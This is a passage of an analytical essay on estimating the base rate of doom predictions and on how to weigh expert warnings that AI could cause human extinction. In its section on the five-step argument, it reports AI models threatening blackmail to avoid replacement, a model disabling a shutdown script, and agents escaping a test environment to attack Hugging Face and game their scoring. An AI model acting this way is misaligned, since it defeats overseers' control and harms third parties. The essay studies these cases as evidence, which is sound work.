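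Few of the claims are independent, however. Survey statisticians have a formula for what happens when cases resemble one another. If any two of n cases have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unconnected and 1 means that they stand or fall together, the cases are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that ρ is only 0.05 across the list, because so many of the claimants worked from the same few books of the Bible. The 181 rows are then worth about 18 cases, and Laplace's rule gives 5 per cent. Adding a thousand more preachers would hardly help, because at that correlation no list can ever be worth more than 20 cases.

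This quantifies the objection to counting every prediction from the same book separately, but it doesn't make 5 per cent a good estimate. As with filtering, the number went up because the data shrank. The correlation shows that a long list of prophecies contains much less information than its length suggests.

### Treating a warning as a signal

All these calculations ask how often claims came true. Another approach is to treat a warning like a smoke alarm and ask how much more often it goes off when there is a fire. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not. Anyone with a starting estimate can then update it by a simple rule:

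odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If 100 of 10,000 suspected dangers are real, the starting estimate is 1 per cent. If experts warn about 80 per cent of the real dangers and 10 per cent of the unreal ones, they issue 80 correct warnings and 990 false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 8, and a new warning has a chance of 80/1,070, or 7.5 per cent, of being right. If the experts instead warn about 40 per cent of the unreal dangers, they issue 3,960 false alarms, the ratio falls to 2, and a new warning has only a 2 per cent chance of being right.

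In the better of those two cases, more than nine in ten warnings are still false. But the 990 false warnings don't show that the experts know nothing, because a warning makes a danger over seven times as likely to be real as it was before. The experts' silence is also informative, since only 20 of the 8,930 dangers they did not mention are real, or about 0.2 per cent.

Prophets are different because they would have made the same predictions whether or not a disaster was coming. William Miller, for example, got his date from the Book of Daniel. His warning was as likely without a danger as with one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it should not change the starting estimate. Prophets' dates are therefore like dates picked at random, and their many failures confirm only that the world rarely ends on a random day. Those failures can't be used to estimate the ratio for someone who looks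 at evidence first.

A critic can accept all this and reply that some experts would also have given their warnings whether or not there was a danger, because alarm brings attention or funding, or because everyone in their field believes the same thing. That is a fair reply, and the dispute is then a factual one about how often these experts would have given this warning if there had been nothing to warn about.

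Hardly anyone has measured that. Studies such as the review of 88 alleged false alarms count how many warnings were false, but the likelihood ratio requires the share of unreal dangers that set off a warning, and nobody keeps a list of the dangers that experts looked at and dismissed. The 31 public health alarms that Allan Mazur re-examined, 18 of which were right, show how much this matters. That record implies a ratio of about 12 if one in ten suspected dangers in those years was real, but only 1.4, barely better than prophecy, if half of them were.

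The starting estimate matters just as much. A warning with a ratio of 8 raises a 10 per cent risk to 47 per cent, but a one-in-a-million risk only to about eight in a million. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, explains that scientists can work out a starting estimate for asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have seen to the rare large ones. It treats asteroids as an exception because they are purely physical, while most other threats to humanity depend on technology and politics.

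Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. If two independent warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 8, their combined ratio is 64, which raises a 1 per cent risk to 39 per cent. If the second expert is relying on the first one's paper, the estimate stays at 7.5 per cent, the figure from the first warning alone. Most endorsements of the 1976 swine flu campaign were dependent in this way.

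### Setting weights with test questions

Weights of a tenth or a half are guesses. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke, of Delft University of Technology, developed a method that sets weights by testing the experts. Analysts have since used it on subjects such as nuclear safety, food poisoning and the long eruption of the volcano on Montserrat.

The analyst adds about ten test questions to the questions that matter. These come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control, experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should have a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer.

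The analyst then works out how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do as badly as this one did. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give a simplified example with ten questions, where about one answer should fall outside the ranges. If three do, a good expert would have luck that bad 7 per cent of the time, and if five do, only 0.2 per cent of the time. That probability is the expert's accuracy score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be safe by saying "between zero and a billion". The weight is

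accuracy × information, if accuracy reaches a cutoff, and otherwise 0.

Accuracy scores vary far more than information scores, so an expert can't make up for being wrong by being precise. The method uses a cutoff to filter out some experts and weights the rest, in both cases by their results rather than their job titles.

In a study of what invasive species cost the North American Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 test questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two received any weight. Counting all nine equally gave similar central estimates of the damage, but the ranges were about a third wider.

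### How well the method works

Recognised experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies, in which only 87 of 322 experts scored above 0.05, the threshold below which statisticians usually reject the claim that someone's ranges are accurate. About a third scored below 0.0001. Citation counts poorly predicted who would do well.

There is now better evidence that Cooke's weights improve forecasts. In an early set of 45 studies, they beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula and the same questions used to set the weights, which favoured them.

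*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) dealt with the second problem, using 49 later studies with 530 experts. It set the weights using about 80 per cent of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges, although equal weights were slightly more accurate. The comparison still used Cooke's formula, and Cooke has co-written much of the research that supports his method.

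The team also checked whether the best experts had just been lucky. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, giving each imaginary expert a random mix of real people's answers. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average accuracy would rank in the top 5 per cent of these shuffles in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The team estimated that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

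Weighting experts by performance seems to add less than asking them for ranges. Averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors about 1.65 times as large as the middle of the performance-weighted combination, and 1.46 times as large as the middle of an equally weighted one. Switching from equal weights to performance weights therefore reduces the typical error by only about a tenth, and most of the gain comes from combining the experts' whole ranges. For example, if one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which neither believes. Spreading the probability over both ranges preserves their disagreement. On the salmonella question, averaging the middle estimates gave 533 positive samples, while combining the ranges gave an answer close to the true figure of 200.

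Ten questions are also very few for judging anyone. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the critics Bolger and Rowe calculated that an analyst would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two people's calibration. Cooke's team saw the effect of using few questions in a 2018 study of melting ice sheets. When they recalculated the weights with different selections of 13 of the 16 test questions, eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight went from no weight to all of it.

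Test questions can also share a cause, as the AI questions in the 2022 extinction tournament did, so that one surprise ruins every answer. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that in three studies with related questions, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. In simulations, the usual scoring rejected up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 per cent. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more can never provide more information than about 15 independent questions would. An analyst who collects more prophecies based on the same scripture can run into the same kind of limit.

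### Why doom forecasters are hard to test

Cooke's method needs living experts, and most of the people on the encyclopedia's list are dead. Those who are alive seldom stated a range that an analyst could score. A coder could try to extract probabilities from old documents, but two coders wouldn't agree on which percentages to assign to "improbable" and "cannot be ruled out".

The subject matter is a bigger obstacle. Colson and Cooke say that test questions must come from the same field as the real ones, because experts are no better than anyone else at general-knowledge questions, and their answers to those don't predict how well they do in their own field. They also say that nobody should use expert judgement in a field with no relevant measurements, such as the behaviour of a god, which rules out most of the list. They say the same about outcomes that depend heavily on how people behave,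 where there may be no expertise in prediction. Many routes to human extinction depend on human behaviour in this way.

The 2022 tournament came closest to testing the accuracy of doom forecasters. Since accuracy on its short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of extinction risk, weighting participants by accuracy would have barely changed the combined estimate. Combining the forecasts did improve accuracy, as the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming nothing would change, but it was not more accurate than extending the trend.

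A good record on ordinary questions also can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. AI as Normal Technology imagines two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1 per cent whenever the truth is lower, even if it is one in a million. The essay calculates that they would need about a hundred million forecasts for their scores to show reliably that the first is better, assuming they forecast different events, so that luck affects each separately. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough, but nobody answers that many either. Disagreements about risks such as extinction are often between 1 per cent and something far smaller, so testing forecasters on ordinary questions would not detect the error that matters most.

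When a coder can't test a claim, the number of its supporters may be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts and found that agreement among them was not, overall, a sign of accuracy. Experts whose ranges tended to be right or wrong on the same questions as their colleagues' did better on panels that were accurate as a whole and worse on inaccurate ones. Agreement was therefore useful only to someone who already knew whether the panel was accurate. These experts were estimating quantities, so the result doesn't undermine agreement that rests on tested physics, such as the agreement that carbon dioxide warms the Earth.

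Cooke's method is more useful for the individual steps in a warning. An analyst can't test anyone on human extinction, but could test volcanologists on eruptions and agronomists on harvests after a cold summer, then weight their judgements about those steps according to their test results. Even then, Colson and Cooke concede in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that a true test on new questions is rarely possible, usually because the quantity people wanted to know never becomes known.

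### Checking a finished base rate

The next table repeats the main calculations with three priors. The "sceptical" prior is equivalent to 100 earlier cases with one success. The last two rows show each prior's starting guess updated with a single warning instead of the list.

| Calculation | Cases | Laplace | Jeffreys | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows count equally | 181 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
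| All rows, with a correlation of 0.05 | 18 | 5.0% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Six scientific claims count fully, the rest half | 93.5 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Six count fully, the rest a tenth | 23.5 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Only the six | 6 | 12.5% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Only von Foerster's paper | 1 | 33% | 25% | 1.0% |
| All rows plus Mazur's 31 health alarms | 212 | 8.9% | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| The six plus Mazur's 31 | 37 | 49% | 49% | 14% |
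| One warning with a ratio of 8 | none | 89% | 89% | 7.5% |
| One warning with a ratio of 2 | none | 67% | 67% | 2.0% |

Depending on how the failures are sorted and weighted, the estimate ranges only from 0.4 to 1 per cent with the sceptical prior, but from 0.5 to 33 per cent with Laplace's. Anyone who publishes a base rate from a list of failures should therefore state the prior beside it, and a reader who can't find one should assume that the base rate depends mostly on the prior.

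The two rows with Mazur's cases show how mixing extinction with lesser harm distorts the estimate. Eighteen correct warnings about things like drugs and pesticides raise the estimate for the six scientific doom claims from 12.5 to 49 per cent, though none of the 18 was about the end of the world. A critic can just as easily make ordinary disasters look almost impossible by putting warnings about harvests and epidemics into a long list of failed prophecies.

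Another warning sign is a total that counts every date as a separate case. Merging each claimant's dates on this list only raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, because most people appear once. In a shorter list with a few persistent prophets like Herbert W. Armstrong, merging could change the estimate severalfold. Shared sources matter more on this list than repeated names, and they are harder to spot because claimants who share a source may have lived centuries apart.

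Pooling certain and uncertain claims can make good forecasters look bad. Suppose twenty committees warn of twenty independent disasters, and each committee gives its disaster a 5 per cent chance of happening. Even if they are all right about the odds, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the disasters happens. A coder who then enters twenty failures has marked accurate forecasts as mistakes. One remedy is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If no disaster happens, a preacher who was certain of one gets a penalty of 1, and a committee that said 5 per cent gets 0.0025. Another remedy is to add up the stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of disasters. Twenty warnings at 5 per cent add up to one expected disaster, so seeing none is not very surprising.

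If the survivorship argument is right, anyone compiling a list was bound to find zero successes among extinction-level claims, so those zeros should not change the prior. People who reject the argument can keep the zeros in the calculation, but they should also publish the result without them. For predictions of famine, plague and war, a count of zero would still be evidence.

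## Placing expert warnings about AI in the sorted list

A coder who adds warnings about AI to the list should begin, as with Flammarion and the comet, by recording what each person claimed, how sure they were and on what condition. Many such claims appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from three AI researchers, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds Neel Nanda's. Yann LeCun's view comes second-hand from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts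 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

| Person | Chance of human extinction from AI | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Effectively zero | No date | None |
| Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | Within a decade | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within a decade | None |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | No date | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No date | None |
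| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Yudkowsky | Certain | No date | Someone builds superhuman AI by present methods |

A decade without catastrophe would hardly refute most of these forecasts. Hinton gave humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving to 2036 and LeCun gave it nearly 100 per cent, so survival would favour LeCun by only about ten to nine. It would count more heavily against Williams, who gave it a 30 per cent chance, but only if his condition holds. It may not, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace in September. Nobody can score Yudkowsky's prediction until someone builds the machine he describes.

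Headlines are as risky a source here as they were in 1910. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A coder should record this as a claim about loss of control, not extinction, with no number given.

The people in the table are also a hand-picked group. Irving and Nanda appear in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from Smartmania, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that safety staff are over-represented.

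### Credentials on both sides

Any credentials filter that includes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also includes LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them. As with Guy McPherson, expertise matters most for the step that makes the claim extreme. For AI, that is the step from an uncontrolled machine to human extinction. Besides software, it involves viruses, power grids, harvests and armies. None of the three trained in those other subjects, so they are no better qualified to rule the step out than to assert it.

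Hinton and LeCun have both made bad short-term forecasts about AI, but one miss each is far too little evidence to rank them as forecasters. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. In early 2022 LeCun said that no language model trained on text alone would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering questions like this correctly within about a year.

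### Asking the whole field

Surveys reduce the problem of hand-picked voices. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the previous round's results.

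| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the survey | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38–51%, depending on wording | 51%, three wordings combined |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines could do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

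These figures cover more than extinction, though they are often quoted as the chance of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That would include a future in which machines make every important decision and nobody dies early. Such a future would belong at the bottom of the severity scale for the encyclopedia's list, among changes without mass death, though it fits poorly there. Nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 10 per cent is extinction.

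Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 question and connected the survey with effective altruism. AI Impacts replied to such criticisms in a FAQ, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Wording does affect the answers. The questions in the last two rows of the table sound nearly the same, but respondents gave dates 56 years apart in the newer survey and 69 years apart in the older one.

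Nine in ten people did not reply, so the result also depends on who did. If researchers who see at least a 10 per cent risk were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the true share holding that view would be 34 per cent instead of 51. If they were half as likely to answer, it would be 68 per cent. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

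The researchers disagree. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more. He usually advises non-experts to trust a consensus but finds none here. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, whose answers were just as scattered. Three professors of mathematics put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to say.

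Researchers who take the risk seriously may still worry more about other problems. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent preferred faster progress and 34 per cent slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted in two years, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

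### Why experts in one field disagree

Severin Field tried to find out what separates people who worry about AI from those who don't. He emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
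|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. One group thinks of AI as a tool that its users can switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to behave like agents and resist being switched off. Yet 77 per cent of the whole sample agreed with the last statement, including many who also thought people overstate the risks.

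Field found that the least worried people also knew the least about the theory behind the worry. The abstract of his paper gives the share who had heard of "instrumental convergence", a central idea in the argument about AI risk, as 21 per cent, but a table in the same paper implies at least 37 per cent. Either way, many experts who reject the argument may not have met it in full. The safety researchers, however, were less familiar with technical machine learning.

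Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help, but his data can't show that learning them makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. The group of safety researchers was also tiny. Its nine average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that about seven people answered. Most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

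### Who enters the field and who pays them

People choose to study AI partly because they expect it to matter, and someone who thinks a technology can transform the world may easily think it can also wreck the world. Earlier surveys fit this pattern. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* cites one from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, while ordinary technical researchers gave about 7 per cent. The effect can be extreme, as at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the audience's average estimate beforehand was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' average in 2023.

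But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that selection may also work the other way, with surveys over-representing people who are optimistic about the field. People convinced that AI will kill everyone have a good reason not to build it, and those who leave the field stop publishing and drop off survey mailing lists.

People on every side have a financial motive. Staff at AI companies often own shares, so a warning that leads to regulation could lose them money, but talk of godlike machines may also attract investors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Coxon denied that the talk of extinction was a marketing stunt. Bengio runs a non-profit that develops safer AI with donors' money, and Yudkowsky has a book to sell. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is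 developing an alternative to today's language models, so he gains if people believe those models are a dead end. Hanania's article on which experts to trust carries an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company offering engineers $300,000 to $400,000 a year.

A coder can't cancel these motives against one another, because nobody knows how strong each is. It is more useful to ask whether a person would have made the same claim if the evidence had been different. Nanda's work on one of the experiments below gives some reason to think he would not have made the same claim.

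### The argument in five steps

Warnings about AI rest on a causal argument, and the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out one version of it. Reduced to its main steps, it claims that:

1. Companies will build AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
2. AI will take over the important decisions, because people hand them over or because it seizes them.
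3. Its goals will conflict with human welfare.
4. People will be unable to take control back.
5. Everyone will die.

For step 2, Growiec and Prettner rely partly on ordinary competition. A firm that waits for a manager to approve each decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Managers who want to keep control may therefore have to give it up, even if no AI rebels.

Step 3 depends partly on the idea that a highly intelligent system can pursue any goal, even a worthless one. It also depends on instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains more resources, and on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Developers who can't define human welfare have to train AI on a stand-in for it, and a powerful system may achieve the stand-in at the expense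 of human welfare.

LeCun rejects this step. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so engineers can build intelligent machines without it. Proponents of instrumental convergence reply that a machine without this urge would still have reason to seek power if power helped it achieve its goal. The two sides disagree about how machines come to have goals, which people can study by experiment.

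Experiments so far partly support step 3. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 language models from several companies access to email in an invented firm. When the models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, many threatened to expose him. The experimenters had left the models few other options, and reported no such behaviour in real use. In the same year Palisade found that an OpenAI model sometimes disabled a script for shutting it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with clear instructions that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the model stopped resisting. It had probably been confused about its orders. Their result weakened a popular piece of evidence for a danger whose probability Nanda himself puts at 10 per cent or more.

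The strongest evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Smartmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know at the time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This is close to what Goodhart's law predicts, because the agents pursued the score and ignored the purpose of the test. But they were already taking part in a hacking exercise, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents doing office work.

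| Step | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | What still rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI surpasses people | Fast progress, such as gold-medal mathematics in 2025 | Whether it extends to all work, and when |
| 2. AI takes the decisions | Companies let agents act for long periods unsupervised | Whether people will give up the final say |
| 3. Goals conflict | Experiments and the Hugging Face attack | Whether more capable systems will have lasting goals of their own |
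| 4. Control is lost for good | None; people could still stop the agents | Whether a much more capable system could prevent that |
| 5. Everyone dies | None | Whether any system would or could do it |

For step 5, Hinton mentions engineered viruses, cyberattacks and "countless other ways", but listing possible methods doesn't show that any of them would kill everyone.

The separate steps also explain how sensible people end up far apart. Suppose one person gives the five steps chances of 80, 50, 40, 50 and 25 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they come to 2 per cent. Someone else who says 90, 80, 70, 80 and 60 per cent gets 24 per cent. The two never differ by more than 35 points on any step, but their answers differ twelvefold. (These numbers are invented, and they cover only this route to extinction. People could also misuse AI deliberately.)

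If a conclusion is graded by its weakest step, the warning of extinction from AI counts as expert judgement, although parts of the argument count as a partly tested causal model. LeCun's confidence that the chance is effectively zero gets the same grade. He also gives a causal explanation, but no experiment has shown that engineers can reliably keep harmful goals out of a system much more capable than they are.

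### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Hinton said of his own figure that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, agree, and conclude that governments should ignore such figures. They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a number nobody can justify, and that all three ways of justifying one fail. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

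An inductive estimate needs past cases, and people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the real uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

A deductive estimate needs a reliable model. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching a known set of six busts for a hidden jewel. Researchers have tried to estimate when AI will match people by assuming it needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption flimsy, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

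The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 extinction tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI at least a 12 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower, so close to zero that it was invisible on the organisers' chart. The forecasters' written explanations contained little that an ordinary person couldn't have thought of. Combining the estimates would not correct a bias that all the forecasters shared.

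They also suspect that some scoring rules push forecasts up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1 per cent to a one-in-a-million event loses almost nothing. A forecaster unsure whether to say zero or 1 per cent is therefore safer saying 1 per cent.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and that it would increase the danger. The reader accepted that policies should do good even if the risk is negligible, but thought that they should also do good if it is high. In a note to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they left out reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a legislature,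 but anyone calculating a base rate needs to consider why the guesses might be too low as well as why they might be too high.

Another reader pointed out that the estimates are even harder to use because they have no clear baseline. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody acts. Nobody can define "no action" for AI, because AI exists only because people act, and companies make their systems more controllable in the normal course of selling them. A forecaster who says 2 per cent may believe that AI is fairly safe, or that it is deadly but governments will stop it in time.

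If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nothing in the past resembles AI closely enough to serve as a reference class, then critics can't cite failed prophecies against warnings about AI. The prophecies of William Miller and Harold Camping resemble superintelligent AI no more closely than the Industrial Revolution does, so a critic who rejects every reference class for AI has to reject the encyclopedia's too.

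### AI warnings beside climate warnings

Defenders of AI warnings often compare themselves with climate scientists. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, argues that AI warnings have more in common with evangelical prophecy. The essay proposes a good test based on the poor record of predictions of the end. Anyone making a new prediction must show how it differs from the old ones and why that difference should make it more reliable.

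Climate scientists pass, in the author's view, because they have published testable projections that mostly held up, and because they expect known causes to keep working as before. AI researchers fail on both counts, because they predict a sudden break with history and their field has a long record of broken promises. A British government review in 1973 found researchers disappointed by 25 years of work, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1981 to 1992, cost $850 million and had little to show for it.

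The essay's ranking is right on method, because no AI researcher has anything like the 17 temperature projections that others could check against decades of measurements. But the climate claims that the author trusts concern heat, floods and damage that may be irreversible. McPherson had no tested model either for the further claim that climate change will kill everyone. A fair comparison would set tested claims about warming beside tested claims about how AI systems behave, and claims that climate change will cause extinction beside claims that AI will.

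AI researchers also no longer consistently overestimate progress. Until about 1990, they mostly expected too much too soon, but in the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected too little. This change does not show that the researchers are right about danger.

Not every AI warning involves a sudden break, either. The competitive pressure Growiec and Prettner describe could work gradually, one decision at a time. The essay's author ranks climate change above AI as a priority but still thinks AI is a real risk and suggests studying it as part of ordinary economic history.

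### What institutions have endorsed

AI warnings have a lot of institutional support, but much of it is for claims weaker than extinction.

| Source | What it supports | Kind of backing |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI risk, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Signed statement |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Loss of control is possible, and experts disagree about how likely | Official assessment |
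| MIT AI Risk Initiative panel | 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years, without more safeguards | Survey of experts |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Median 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment | Survey of researchers |

The 2023 statement is a single sentence declaring that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and leaders from Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. They agreed that the risk is large enough to deserve attention but did not commit to any probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could honestly sign it.

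Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which more than thirty countries have nominated experts. The 2026 edition came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face. The report found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for people to lose control of them, though those abilities were improving, and did not estimate the chance of extinction. It is AI's closest equivalent to the official climate assessments, and a coder should enter it as support for a possibility. Bengio contributed to both documents, so they are not fully independent.

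NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that an MIT panel of more than 270 experts gave a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused financial losses on that scale. A headline writer could put this 10 per cent next to Hinton's and make two very different claims look like agreement.

Some expert support covers only one step of the argument. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers about AI that builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. The researchers disagreed about whether such an explosion could happen. A coder shouldn't record a researcher as predicting extinction just because they expect fast progress.

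*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* later appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, but publication adds little weight to the respondents' opinions, because the referees approved only the survey's methods. The paper also cautions against treating expert forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth.

### Where the warnings fit

The next table places AI warnings in the groups from the encyclopedia's list. Its last two columns give each group's estimate under Laplace's rule and under the sceptical prior, which starts from 1 per cent.

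| Rule for the reference class | Do AI warnings fit? | Laplace | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any doom prediction | Yes | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Made by people with scientific credentials at the time | Yes | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Made by trained people who name a natural or technical cause | Yes | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| The same, after checking who said what | Yes, if entered as chances | 20% | 1.0% |
| Supported by a journal or governments | Only as a possibility | 25% | 1.0% |
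| Made by trained people, about extinction itself | Some do | 33% | 1.0% |
| Based on a causal model with every step tested | No | No cases | No cases |

Expert warnings about AI best fit the third or fourth row. Hinton and Bengio are trained researchers who name a technical cause, and others can test some of their reasoning. The critic complains that defenders pick a flattering reference class. This is correct about the Laplace figures, but it hardly matters for the sceptical ones, which never exceed 1 per cent.

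None of these groups matches AI warnings in how certain they claim to be, because the encyclopedia lists hardly any forecasts that give a 10 per cent chance. Better matches are the 1976 committee that called a swine flu pandemic possible and the two physicists who could not rule out an ice age. Neither disaster happened, but nobody in either case had said it was likely.

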